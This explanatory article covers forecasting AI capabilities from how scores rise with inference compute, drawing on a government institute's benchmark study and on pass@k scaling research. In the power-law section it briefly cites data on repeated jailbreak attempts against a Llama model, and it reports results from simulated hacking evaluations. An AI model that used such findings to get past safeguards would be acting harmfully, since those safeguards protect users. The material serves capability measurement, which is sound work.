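# Forecasting future AI models from how today's models improve with more thinking

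## What the forecast claims

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both training the model and using it take computation. In training, the developer uses large amounts of text and practice problems to adjust billions of the model's internal numbers, then freezes them. Each token the finished model writes takes further computation, which researchers call inference compute or test-time compute.

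A reasoning model is a language model further trained, with rewards for correct answers, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. In those steps it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. On many hard problems, it does better with a larger thinking budget, which is the amount of computation the user lets it use on one task, measured in tokens, money or time.

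Anyone with enough money can set that budget far above what people pay in ordinary use. Some researchers think the results show in advance what later models will do cheaply. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, called test-time compute "a window into the future" in *RL for LLMs*, a guest lecture he gave on 1 May 2026 for Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*. He wrote on a slide that "Capabilities that cost $1M today might cost $100 next year," and added that people can use the time in between to prepare.

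### Ways to spend a budget

A compute budget can go into one long attempt or many separate ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the first serial scaling and the second parallel scaling. In a serial attempt, each step can build on earlier ones, but the user has to wait. Parallel attempts can all run at once, though they may repeat the same mistake, as Liu points out in *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's talk.

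Parallel attempts also produce many answers, from which one must be chosen. The method that needs the least computation is voting, which picks the most common answer. Brown's example is Minerva, a 2022 Google model whose score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting. The gain flattened out before 100 samples. Voting fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the right answer, and taking more samples doesn't fix this.

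A verifier, which is anything that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, does better. Examples are a unit test for a piece of code and a program that checks proofs. Verifiers help because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. In an interview that The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore* reproduces, Brown describes a model that can sort a list only by a slow method. If it happens to produce a fast method, anybody can see at once that the list was sorted sooner. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that, under certain conditions, the advantage of methods with verification over those without it grows with the budget, and supports the argument with experiments on fairly small models.

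Two scores distinguish these cases. Pass@1 is the average share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k independent attempts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%, but when p is zero, every attempt fails. Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which attempt was correct, so a user needs a verifier to achieve that score in practice.

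Some evaluations give the model oracle feedback, meaning that the evaluator tells it whether each answer it submits is correct. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main tests with and without this feedback, because a model that is told its answer is wrong can keep searching when it might otherwise have stopped.

### From game search to o1

Game programs used extra computation when choosing a move well before language models used it to answer questions. Brown worked on poker at Carnegie Mellon University, where research groups had been competing to train ever larger models ahead of play. In 2015 the university's program Claudico lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Brown and Tuomas Sandholm then developed ways for a program to plan during a hand by analyzing the part of the game it had reached in more depth. Their next program, Libratus, beat professionals in a 2017 match. Go offers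 a cleaner comparison because the same trained system can play with or without search. On Brown's chart, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was superhuman with search but not without it.

Language models had no equally general method at the time. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, presented one on 12 September 2024. It included two charts of o1's pass@1 on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. The first shows the score rising as OpenAI trained the model for longer, and the second shows it rising as the model spent longer thinking. The second chart is an inference scaling curve, a plot of score against thinking budget, and all the forecasts start from a curve of this kind.

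The announcement also reported results for parallel attempts. On the 2024 exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when its final answer was the most common of 64, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 answers. OpenAI also trained a specialised version for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold, without a separate method for choosing among its programs. The contest's grader identified the best ones, so the higher score is closer to pass@k than to a score achievable under contest rules.

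### Reading a logarithmic budget axis

Both o1 charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis, and the picture is easy to misread. On such an axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from $1 to $10 is as wide as the step from $100 to $1,000. A straight line then means that the score follows

score = a + b × log₁₀(budget),

where a is the score at a budget of one unit and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose a model scores 40% at $1 per problem and b is ten points. It scores 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. The first ten points cost an extra $9 and the last ten cost an extra $900, though the line looks equally steep throughout.

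Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many people were too impressed by o1, because steady progress along the line needs exponentially growing computation and plain repeated sampling with a perfect check produces similar-looking lines. OpenAI had also left the numbers off the computation axis, so outsiders could not work out how much computation each step took. The line cannot stay straight forever, since no score can pass 100%. Over a wide enough range the curve is S-shaped. It is roughly straight from about 20% to 80%, then levels off until more computation adds almost nothing.

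A better model can change such a curve in several ways. The curve may shift left, so that the thinking needed for each score falls by the same factor. It may become steeper, so that each tenfold increase in thinking adds more points, or it may level off at a higher score. Forethought ranks the left shift as the least impressive of these, which is fair as a judgment of research progress. But it is the most convenient for a forecaster, who can then draw the new curve from the old one knowing only the size of the shift.

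The range of budgets has widened since those charts. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Scaffolds, programs that prompt a model repeatedly and pass its results along, now run for days or weeks. A week is about 60,000 times as long as ten seconds, and adding more agents increases the budget further.

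OpenAI added roughly 10,000 agents in September 2026 to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026). The agents took 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the computation cost about $2.7 million, compared with an average of $110 for nine other open problems that AI systems solved. Both estimates are very rough, but they differ far too much for a single "cost of solving an open problem" to be very meaningful.

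### How far ahead the window looks

Brown's slide shows the cost falling from $1 million to $100, a factor of 10,000, in a year. Forethought made much the same argument in January 2025 but assumed that costs would fall far more slowly. One version of o3 had just scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. Forethought assumed that costs fall about fourfold a year and judged that the result gave an early indication of what models could do at ordinary prices in 2030. At that rate, Brown's 10,000-fold drop would take between six and seven years.

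The two rates measure slightly different things. Forethought combined cheaper hardware with the historical trend in training efficiency. Brown had particular hard results in mind. In the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), Brown guessed that the cost of one such result drops ten- to a hundredfold with each model release, with releases two or three months apart. Four tenfold drops make a 10,000-fold drop, so the slide is consistent with the low end of that guess. Still, whether the window extends one year ahead or six makes a big difference to someone who wants to prepare.

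The result was a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An unreleased OpenAI model found it in the spring of 2026, on what Brown called a "dirt cheap" budget. Other people then found that GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, could also reach the disproof if they had it list possible strategies and steered it along the promising ones. Brown infers that a general scaffold that tried every strategy on the list would probably have reached the disproof without this help, at a cost of between $1,000 and $100,000. If so, the older model with a large budget did preview what the newer one could do with a small budget. The example illustrates the idea well, but it is fairly weak evidence, because Brown does not describe anyone running that scaffold and the people steering GPT-5.5 already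 knew that a disproof existed.

### Three claims and what each assumes

Talk of a window into the future runs together three claims, which can fail separately:

- (a) Continuation: the same model will score higher at budgets nobody has tested yet.
- (b) Preview: a successor, meaning a later model not yet trained, will match at an ordinary budget what today's model achieves at a large one.
- (c) Whole curve: a forecaster can predict the successor's score at every budget, before the successor exists.

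Continuation concerns a single model and requires above all that the curve has not reached its plateau. Whether it has depends on both the task and the model. Brown gives two extreme cases: recalling Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, where a week of thought adds nothing to a few seconds, and sudoku, which even random guessing eventually solves because anyone can check a filled grid. Most tasks lie somewhere in between. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes extra computation as most valuable for models of middling skill, since a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures and a very strong one has little left to gain.

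Projecting the trend forward also assumes that something can pick out the right answer as the number of attempts grows, and that the test itself does not limit the results. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may only reflect a time limit or a cap on the number of turns. Brown said on the podcast that models were still improving at 100 million tokens in the institute's tests. Brown thought evaluators could probably project the slope further, but said there had been little research on doing so.

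The preview claim doesn't need this extrapolation. Someone can run today's model at $1 million, record what it achieves, and wait for a later model to match it at ordinary cost. The claim does assume that training will make the same achievement cheaper by a large enough factor. That factor is the exchange rate, meaning how many times more thinking the older model needs to match the newer one. A forecaster also has to define "ordinary" ($100 on Brown's slide, about $3 in Forethought's comparison) and "match", because two models can get the same score by solving different problems. If today's model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, the claim also assumes that training will make such successes reliable. If it relied on oracle feedback, the successor's users may not have that help.

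Even where all of that holds, the preview works in only one direction. If today's model reaches a result at great expense, that is a reason to expect later models to reach it cheaply, but a failure at great expense is much weaker evidence about the successor. Brown's own example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Spending more on it would have revealed almost nothing about what later models could do. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown compared such a model to a pigeon, which would get no better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years.

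The whole-curve claim asks for the most. Its simplest form is the horizontal shift, the assumption that the successor has its predecessor's curve moved towards smaller budgets with the shape unchanged:

new score at budget B = old score at budget r × B,

where r is the exchange rate. With r at 100, the successor does for $10 what the older model did for $1,000, and for $1,000 what the older model would have done for $100,000. So r must be the same at every budget, and both models must level off at the same height. The preview claim needs the equation to hold, or to err on the low side, at just one budget.

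McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. A horizontal shift would also produce higher scores, as long as the older curve was still rising, so this finding doesn't show whether the equation holds. The equation would fail if a successor's score kept rising after its predecessor's had truly levelled off.

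A forecaster may have to predict more than one curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that a single overall exponent for returns to thinking is less stable than a family of exponents that vary with the task, the verifier and how the model spends its budget. An exchange rate measured on competition mathematics may therefore be wrong for software. To predict a future model's curve, a forecaster would want a law that takes both training and thinking as inputs, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) leaves defining one to future work.

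## Measuring how the score rises with the thinking budget

The shape of an inference scaling curve doesn't depend only on the model, because an evaluator has to make a series of choices before plotting it, and most of them can change the result. The fullest example so far is a June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

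### Choosing the tasks

A curve has room to rise only if the model fails some tasks at an ordinary budget, so the study uses tests that models still found hard. Five benchmarks make up the main experiment:

- Terminal-Bench: jobs on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: changes to real software
- FrontierMath: expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions from many disciplines
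- HealthBench: medical conversations, scored against doctors' checklists

Three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI took all five tests. The study also reuses AISI's earlier data from two hacking tests. One is a set of 71 short exercises in which the model must find a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Some questions become unusable when a model can answer many times, as in pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could try every option. Repeated attempts also magnify grading errors, because each wrong answer is another one the grader might accept. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader, itself a language model, accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. This implies that grading errors inflate the score by at most 0.5 points with ten attempts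 and at most 4.9 points with a hundred. Faulty tasks usually lower scores instead. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks.

### Tokens, money or time

Tokens are the easiest unit to count, and the counts are the easiest for others to reproduce. McFadyen and colleagues count every token the model reads or writes, including the history an agent rereads at each turn. But tokens differ in price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so ten million tokens could cost between $50 and $300, depending on the mix of input and output. Tokens from two different models are even less comparable.

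The forecast is ultimately about money, but plotting the score against dollars can mislead. A price cut moves the whole curve to the left even though the model is the same, so a forecaster who compares curves from different months may mistake cheaper hardware for a better model. Token prices also leave out some costs. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, argues in a July 2026 review of capability metrics that spending should ideally include all costs, such as those of the experiments an agent runs.

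Time matters to a user who is waiting, but it is a poor measure of computation. OpenAI sells a fast mode of GPT-5.5 that writes tokens 1.5 times as fast for 2.5 times the price, so switching it on moves a result left on a time axis and right on a money axis. Time is an even worse measure when agents work in parallel. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would appear at 88 hours on a time axis, which wouldn't show that about 10,000 agents worked on it.

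For forecasting, it is probably best to record input and output tokens separately, along with the prices on the day, so that anyone can redo the conversion to money later.

### Setting the cap

A low cap on an evaluation's token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a task called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with less than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, in an earlier set of hacking tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

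The caps in the June study range from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. To measure what these larger caps add, McFadyen and colleagues needed to know how many tokens evaluators usually allow, but many evaluators publish a time limit or a maximum number of turns instead. A turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. The researchers therefore counted the tokens their own runs had used by the time they reached the published limit. For SWE-Bench Pro, a limit of 50 turns corresponded to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million.

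An evaluator who suspects that a token cap is too low can raise it and measure again. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes such a check on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose curve showed little sign of a plateau. Quadrupling the budget to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. According to the same note, an agent short of tokens may "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the end, so the cap itself can cause a late rise in the score.

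Another method uses the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and the security company Irregular suggest looking for the budget where it is lowest. That makes sense for getting solutions at the lowest price, but a forecaster should test well past that budget to see what the model can do at great expense.

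### Summaries, resubmission and feedback

A higher cap helps only if the run can continue. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and the smallest window in the June study held 200,000 tokens. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced earlier turns with a summary the model had written, and the model continued from there.

McFadyen and colleagues also let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, they prompted it to refine that answer or try something substantially different. To avoid paying for repeated answers, the software ended the run if a separate language model judged that three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

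Without oracle feedback, the model received the same neutral acknowledgement whether its answer was right or wrong. With oracle feedback, the run ended at the first correct answer. (On HealthBench, the model was told how many points it had scored.) The hacking data come only from runs with oracle feedback.

### Repeating runs and drawing the curve

Two runs of the same model on the same task can end differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a software benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The June study used five runs per task in each condition.

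Running each task more times doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard requires at least five tries per task, but when *Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings* treated the 89 tasks as a sample from a larger pool, it found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs of agents differed by no more than noise.

To draw the curve, the evaluator notes the token count at which each run first produced a correct answer. The score at budget t is then

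S(t) = (runs with a correct answer by t tokens) ÷ (all runs).

Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve steps up to 20%, 40% and 60% at those points, then stays at 60%. HealthBench gives partial credit, so each of its runs counts for its best score from the point where it reaches that score.

A curve like this can never fall, since a run keeps its credit even if the model later changes a right answer to a wrong one. Its points also all come from the same long runs. METR warns that this gives the same results as separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how much budget it expects to have left. If agents start differently when they expect a larger budget, as people do when they have a week rather than a day, the curve is too low at small budgets and therefore too steep, though METR says nobody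 knows how large the effect is.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues describe a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens in total. In AISI's earlier tests with the same cap, a run cost about $10 on average. At that rate, the 535 runs would cost roughly $5,000 per model. A government institute can afford that, but the bill would grow quickly with caps in the billions of tokens.

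### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows the average gain from the larger budgets in the main experiment, across the six models and both feedback conditions. The figure after ± is the spread. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, from the usual budget to the cap.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold step |
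|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1M | 10M | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. That is true of the budgets they compared, but Terminal-Bench's small gain is due more to the high starting budget than to the model. Going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens is only about a seventh of a tenfold step on a logarithmic axis. Per tenfold step, the Terminal-Bench score rises almost as fast as the FrontierMath score. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench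 is the real exception, since a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing to the score.

The average FrontierMath gain deserves less weight than its size suggests. The score is based on 12 problems worth 8.3 points each, so the gain is only about one and a half more problems solved. The spread is nearly as large as the gain, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

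### The slope at the cap

Whether a curve has levelled off is partly a matter of definition. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and convert the gain into points per tenfold increase:

slope at the cap = [score(cap) − score(cap ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀(2).

A curve counts as having reached a plateau when its slope is below one point per tenfold increase in the thinking budget. For example, if a model scores 61.4% at 5 million tokens and 62.0% at its cap of 10 million, the slope is 0.6 / log₁₀(2), or about 2.0 points, so the curve still counts as rising. If the model had scored 61.8% at 5 million tokens, the slope would be about 0.7 and the curve would count as flat.

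That threshold, equivalent to 0.3 points over the last doubling, is very small for the amount of data. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model has 500 runs per feedback condition, so one late success leaves the curve "flat" and a second makes it "rising". On FrontierMath there are only 60 runs, and one late success gives a slope of 5.5. The labels for individual models are therefore shaky, and patterns that hold across all or nearly all models are more trustworthy.

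On Terminal-Bench, the scores of all six models were still rising at the cap, as were those of all ten models on the short hacking exercises. On HealthBench, all six models' scores flattened within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of six models' scores flattened between the usual budget and the cap. The height of a plateau matters as well. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of the five models tested both levelled off, but the oldest seems to have got stuck early, while the newest had completed most of the attack.

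Other evidence on plateaus is less favourable for forecasting. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off in every release period it examines, although the largest useful budget grows over time. This is compatible with AISI's results, because a curve that still rises at 10 million tokens may well flatten at 100 million. AISI treats scores from curves that are still rising as lower bounds.

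### False plateaus

A curve also goes flat when something other than the model's ability stops the run. If an evaluator allows 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, the curve ends at around 473,000 tokens however high the token cap is. Time limits have the same effect. Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows between ten minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes, and a slow connection or a busy machine uses up some of that time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a six-point gap on this benchmark between the setups with the most and least computing resources. The benchmark's maintainers have since recalibrated its limits on time, processors and memory, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has fewer timeouts than the previous version.

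Poor handling of the context window is harder to spot, because the run continues. An agent that loses track of what it has tried will use more tokens repeating it. AISI gives this kind of failure as part of the reason extra budget rarely helped models before November 2025.

A lack of feedback can also end a search. In the June study, most runs without feedback stopped because the model kept giving the same answer. This happened in about two thirds of the runs on Terminal-Bench and between 92% and 100% on the other four benchmarks, and the rest ran out of tokens. So the flat stretch up to the 10-million-token cap on those four mostly reflects runs that had already stopped, and it isn't good evidence that the model kept thinking up to the cap without improving.

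Splitting the budget across several fresh runs is one way around this. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten separate runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, switching to ten runs raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by less than three points, and some of the newest models did better with one long run.

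HealthBench showed the largest rise, from 50% to 78% on a pass-or-fail version of its score, but much of that could be noise. When the researchers checked the grader against two stronger models, it had scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high, on a scale where the pass mark was 0.38. Such errors inflate the result because the best of ten attempts will tend to be one that the grader overrated. The researchers argue that the errors cancel out because about as many answers scored too low, but that holds only for an average. If the errors were independent, ten attempts would have an 84% chance of including at least one answer overrated by that much. The errors cluster by question, which lowers that chance but doesn't remove the bias. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) makes the general point that naively combining runs gives overly optimistic estimates.

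### What oracle feedback adds

Oracle feedback removes one kind of false plateau, but it can also create a false rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models got about 24% of questions right with their first answer. With further answers, they reached about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. Someone asking the model a new question of this kind has no answer key, so they can't get the extra 17 points.

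Even the 33% is too high, because the evaluators gave credit if any of the model's answers was correct, while a user would have to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct answer stayed with it. A small pilot suggests that a language model choosing among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

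How much this matters depends on the task. A programmer with a good set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, has something close to an oracle. Oracle feedback also made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. For questions that nobody can check easily, a forecaster should start from the curve without feedback, scored on the model's final answer.

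### Comparing generations at matched budgets

A forecast needs at least two curves covering the same budgets, one for an older model and one for a newer model. Brown argued in the Stanford lecture, using GPT-5.5 as an example, that the right way to evaluate a model is to plot its score against compute or time. The abstract of Brown's later talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, also says that single-number benchmarks obscure capability.

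OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 gives each model one score per benchmark. GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, by 82.7% to 75.1% on Terminal-Bench, 81.8% to 79.0% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, and 58.6% to 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, so the table compares the models at different budgets on those two benchmarks. The 0.9-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro may therefore understate the progress between the models.

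Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.5 used half as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and that its score rises by ten points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Giving it as many tokens as GPT-5.4 would add 10 × log₁₀(2), or about three points, and widen its lead on SWE-Bench Pro from 0.9 points to about 3.9. The lead also depends on whether the models are compared at equal tokens or equal cost, because GPT-5.5 costs more per token. If its tokens cost twice as much, the two models would already have cost the same to run, and the lead at equal cost would be 0.9 points.

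Outsiders can rarely make this correction with actual figures. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of results on their benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget.

Comparing models at a single matched budget is also not enough, because the measured rate of improvement can depend on which budget is used. AISI estimated the length of hacking tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. For one recent model, this length was about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and about four hours at 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend across models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

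## Extending the curve beyond the budgets tested

If a curve is still rising at the largest budget an evaluator can test, a forecaster has to extend it. The usual method is to fit a formula to the runs at smaller budgets and calculate its value at the larger one. But several formulas can fit those runs equally well and still give very different values at larger budgets.

### Three formulas that fit the same data

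These three are common choices, where a, b and c are numbers the forecaster adjusts to fit the data:

- Straight line: score = a + b × log₁₀(budget)
- Exponentiated power law: score = exp(−a × budget⁻ᵇ)
- Saturating curve: score = c ÷ (1 + a × budget⁻ᵇ), which levels off at a ceiling of c

Suppose a model scores 20%, 30% and 40% at budgets of 1, 10 and 100. All three formulas match these scores to the nearest point:

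| Formula | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Exponentiated power law | 20% | 30% | 40% | 59% | 74% | 84% |
| Saturating curve, ceiling 60% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 53% | 58% | 60% |

Each formula also makes an assumption about where the curve ends. The straight line eventually passes 100%, so it must fail somewhere. The exponentiated power law approaches 100%, which assumes the model would solve every problem with enough budget. The saturating curve allows a lower ceiling, but that ceiling is hard to estimate from scores far below it. In this example, any ceiling from 50% to 100% gives a score within about one point of 30% at a budget of 10.

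### Deriving pass@k from single problems

For parallel attempts, a forecaster can start from the individual problems instead of picking a formula by eye. The score on a test of N problems is the average of the formula for a single problem, where pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i in one attempt:

pass@k = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

The whole curve therefore follows from how the success rates are spread across problems. Suppose that half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001:

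| Attempts per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half solved | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder half solved | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| pass@k | 5% | 33% | 55% | 82% |

The four pass@k scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis, rising about 25 points per tenfold increase in attempts. But the underlying relationship is not a straight line. Extended to 10,000 attempts, the line gives about 107%, while the true score is just under 100%.

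The curve isn't straight between those points either. From 50 to 100 attempts it rises by only 2.6 percentage points, because the model has already solved nearly all of the easier half of the problems but few of the harder half. A forecaster who extended that slope, about nine points per tenfold increase in attempts, would predict 63% at 1,000 attempts instead of 82%.

The far end of the curve depends almost entirely on the harder half of the problems, and a small sample contains very little information about that half. If the test has 100 problems and the model gets ten attempts at each, the harder half receives 500 attempts. If each of those attempts has a 0.001 chance of success, there is a 61% chance that all 500 fail. An evaluator who saw this could not tell whether the success rate per attempt was 0, 0.001 or 0.003. The score at 1,000 attempts would be 50% if the rate was 0, 82% if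 it was 0.001, and 98% if it was 0.003.

### Where the power laws come from

Most of the research on this question reuses data from *Large Language Monkeys*, by Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024). They gave two of Meta's Llama 3 models 10,000 attempts at each problem in four tests of mathematics and programming, with 128 to 140 problems per test. An exponentiated power law fitted most of the curves well, though it did noticeably worse on a set of formal proofs. They fitted it to the full set of attempts, so the good fit doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the curves from fewer attempts.

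Repeated attempts helped some very weak models. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But all eight models in another family, Pythia, solved none of them in 10,000 attempts. The data can't show whether Pythia's chances were tiny or zero.

A power law is surprising here because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law, the failure rate falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is far slower.

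Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k and failed most of those well below it, so the overall failure rate is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If that share falls by a constant factor each time the threshold falls tenfold, the overall failure rate follows a power law, even though the failure rate on any single problem does not. More precisely, they proved that the overall failure rate falls as k⁻ᵇ when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, and that the reverse also holds under mild conditions.

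In the simplest case, a test's problems have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the failure rate after k attempts per problem is exactly 1/(k + 1). The share of problems solved, plotted against k on a logarithmic axis, forms a nearly straight line when as many problems have success rates between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. Each tenfold increase in attempts then solves about the same number of new problems, until no harder problems are left.

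The explanation also accounts for an exception in data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. Failures to jailbreak one Llama model fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Every prompt succeeded within the allotted attempts, so no group of very hard cases slowed the average decline.

Schaeffer and colleagues used this result to estimate the exponent b from the spread of success rates. On synthetic data, this cut the relative error in b about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve. They equate this improvement to using 100 to 10,000 times less computation, but the synthetic data followed a known power law, and a real benchmark may not follow one.

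An exponent can also change with training. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyzes a simplified model in which more training data makes failures fall faster as k grows, up to a limit set by the problems. If language models behave similarly, a forecaster can't simply reuse an older model's exponent for its successor.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a few dozen

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found serious problems with fitting a line to the logarithms of pass@k and k. Neighbouring points on the curve come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The fitted lines often predicted scores above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' approach did better but consistently underestimated scores at large k.

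Their replacement has three steps:

1. Spend the next attempt on a problem with the fewest successes so far, choosing the least-attempted one if several are tied.
2. Find the beta distribution (a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1) that makes the observed numbers of successes most likely.
3. Average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over that distribution.

The first step matters because extra attempts at an easy problem hardly change the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a test in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and the rest are impossible, so the score can never pass 50%. When they divided a limited number of attempts evenly, the method couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecast was too high. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved half quickly corrected the forecast.

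They also tested the method on recorded attempts at mathematics, programming and jailbreaking tasks, using 10,000 attempts per problem as the ground truth. With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, which is fewer than 100 per problem, the method's predictions were closer to the truth than those of the older methods. For some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower, so typical errors were about a third as large.

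In one simulation with 64 problems and 256 attempts in total, the typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with five for the older distribution-fitting method under the same allocation. This was an easy test because the simulated success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is itself a beta distribution, and the true value at k = 1,000 was 99.9%.

### What more problems cannot fix

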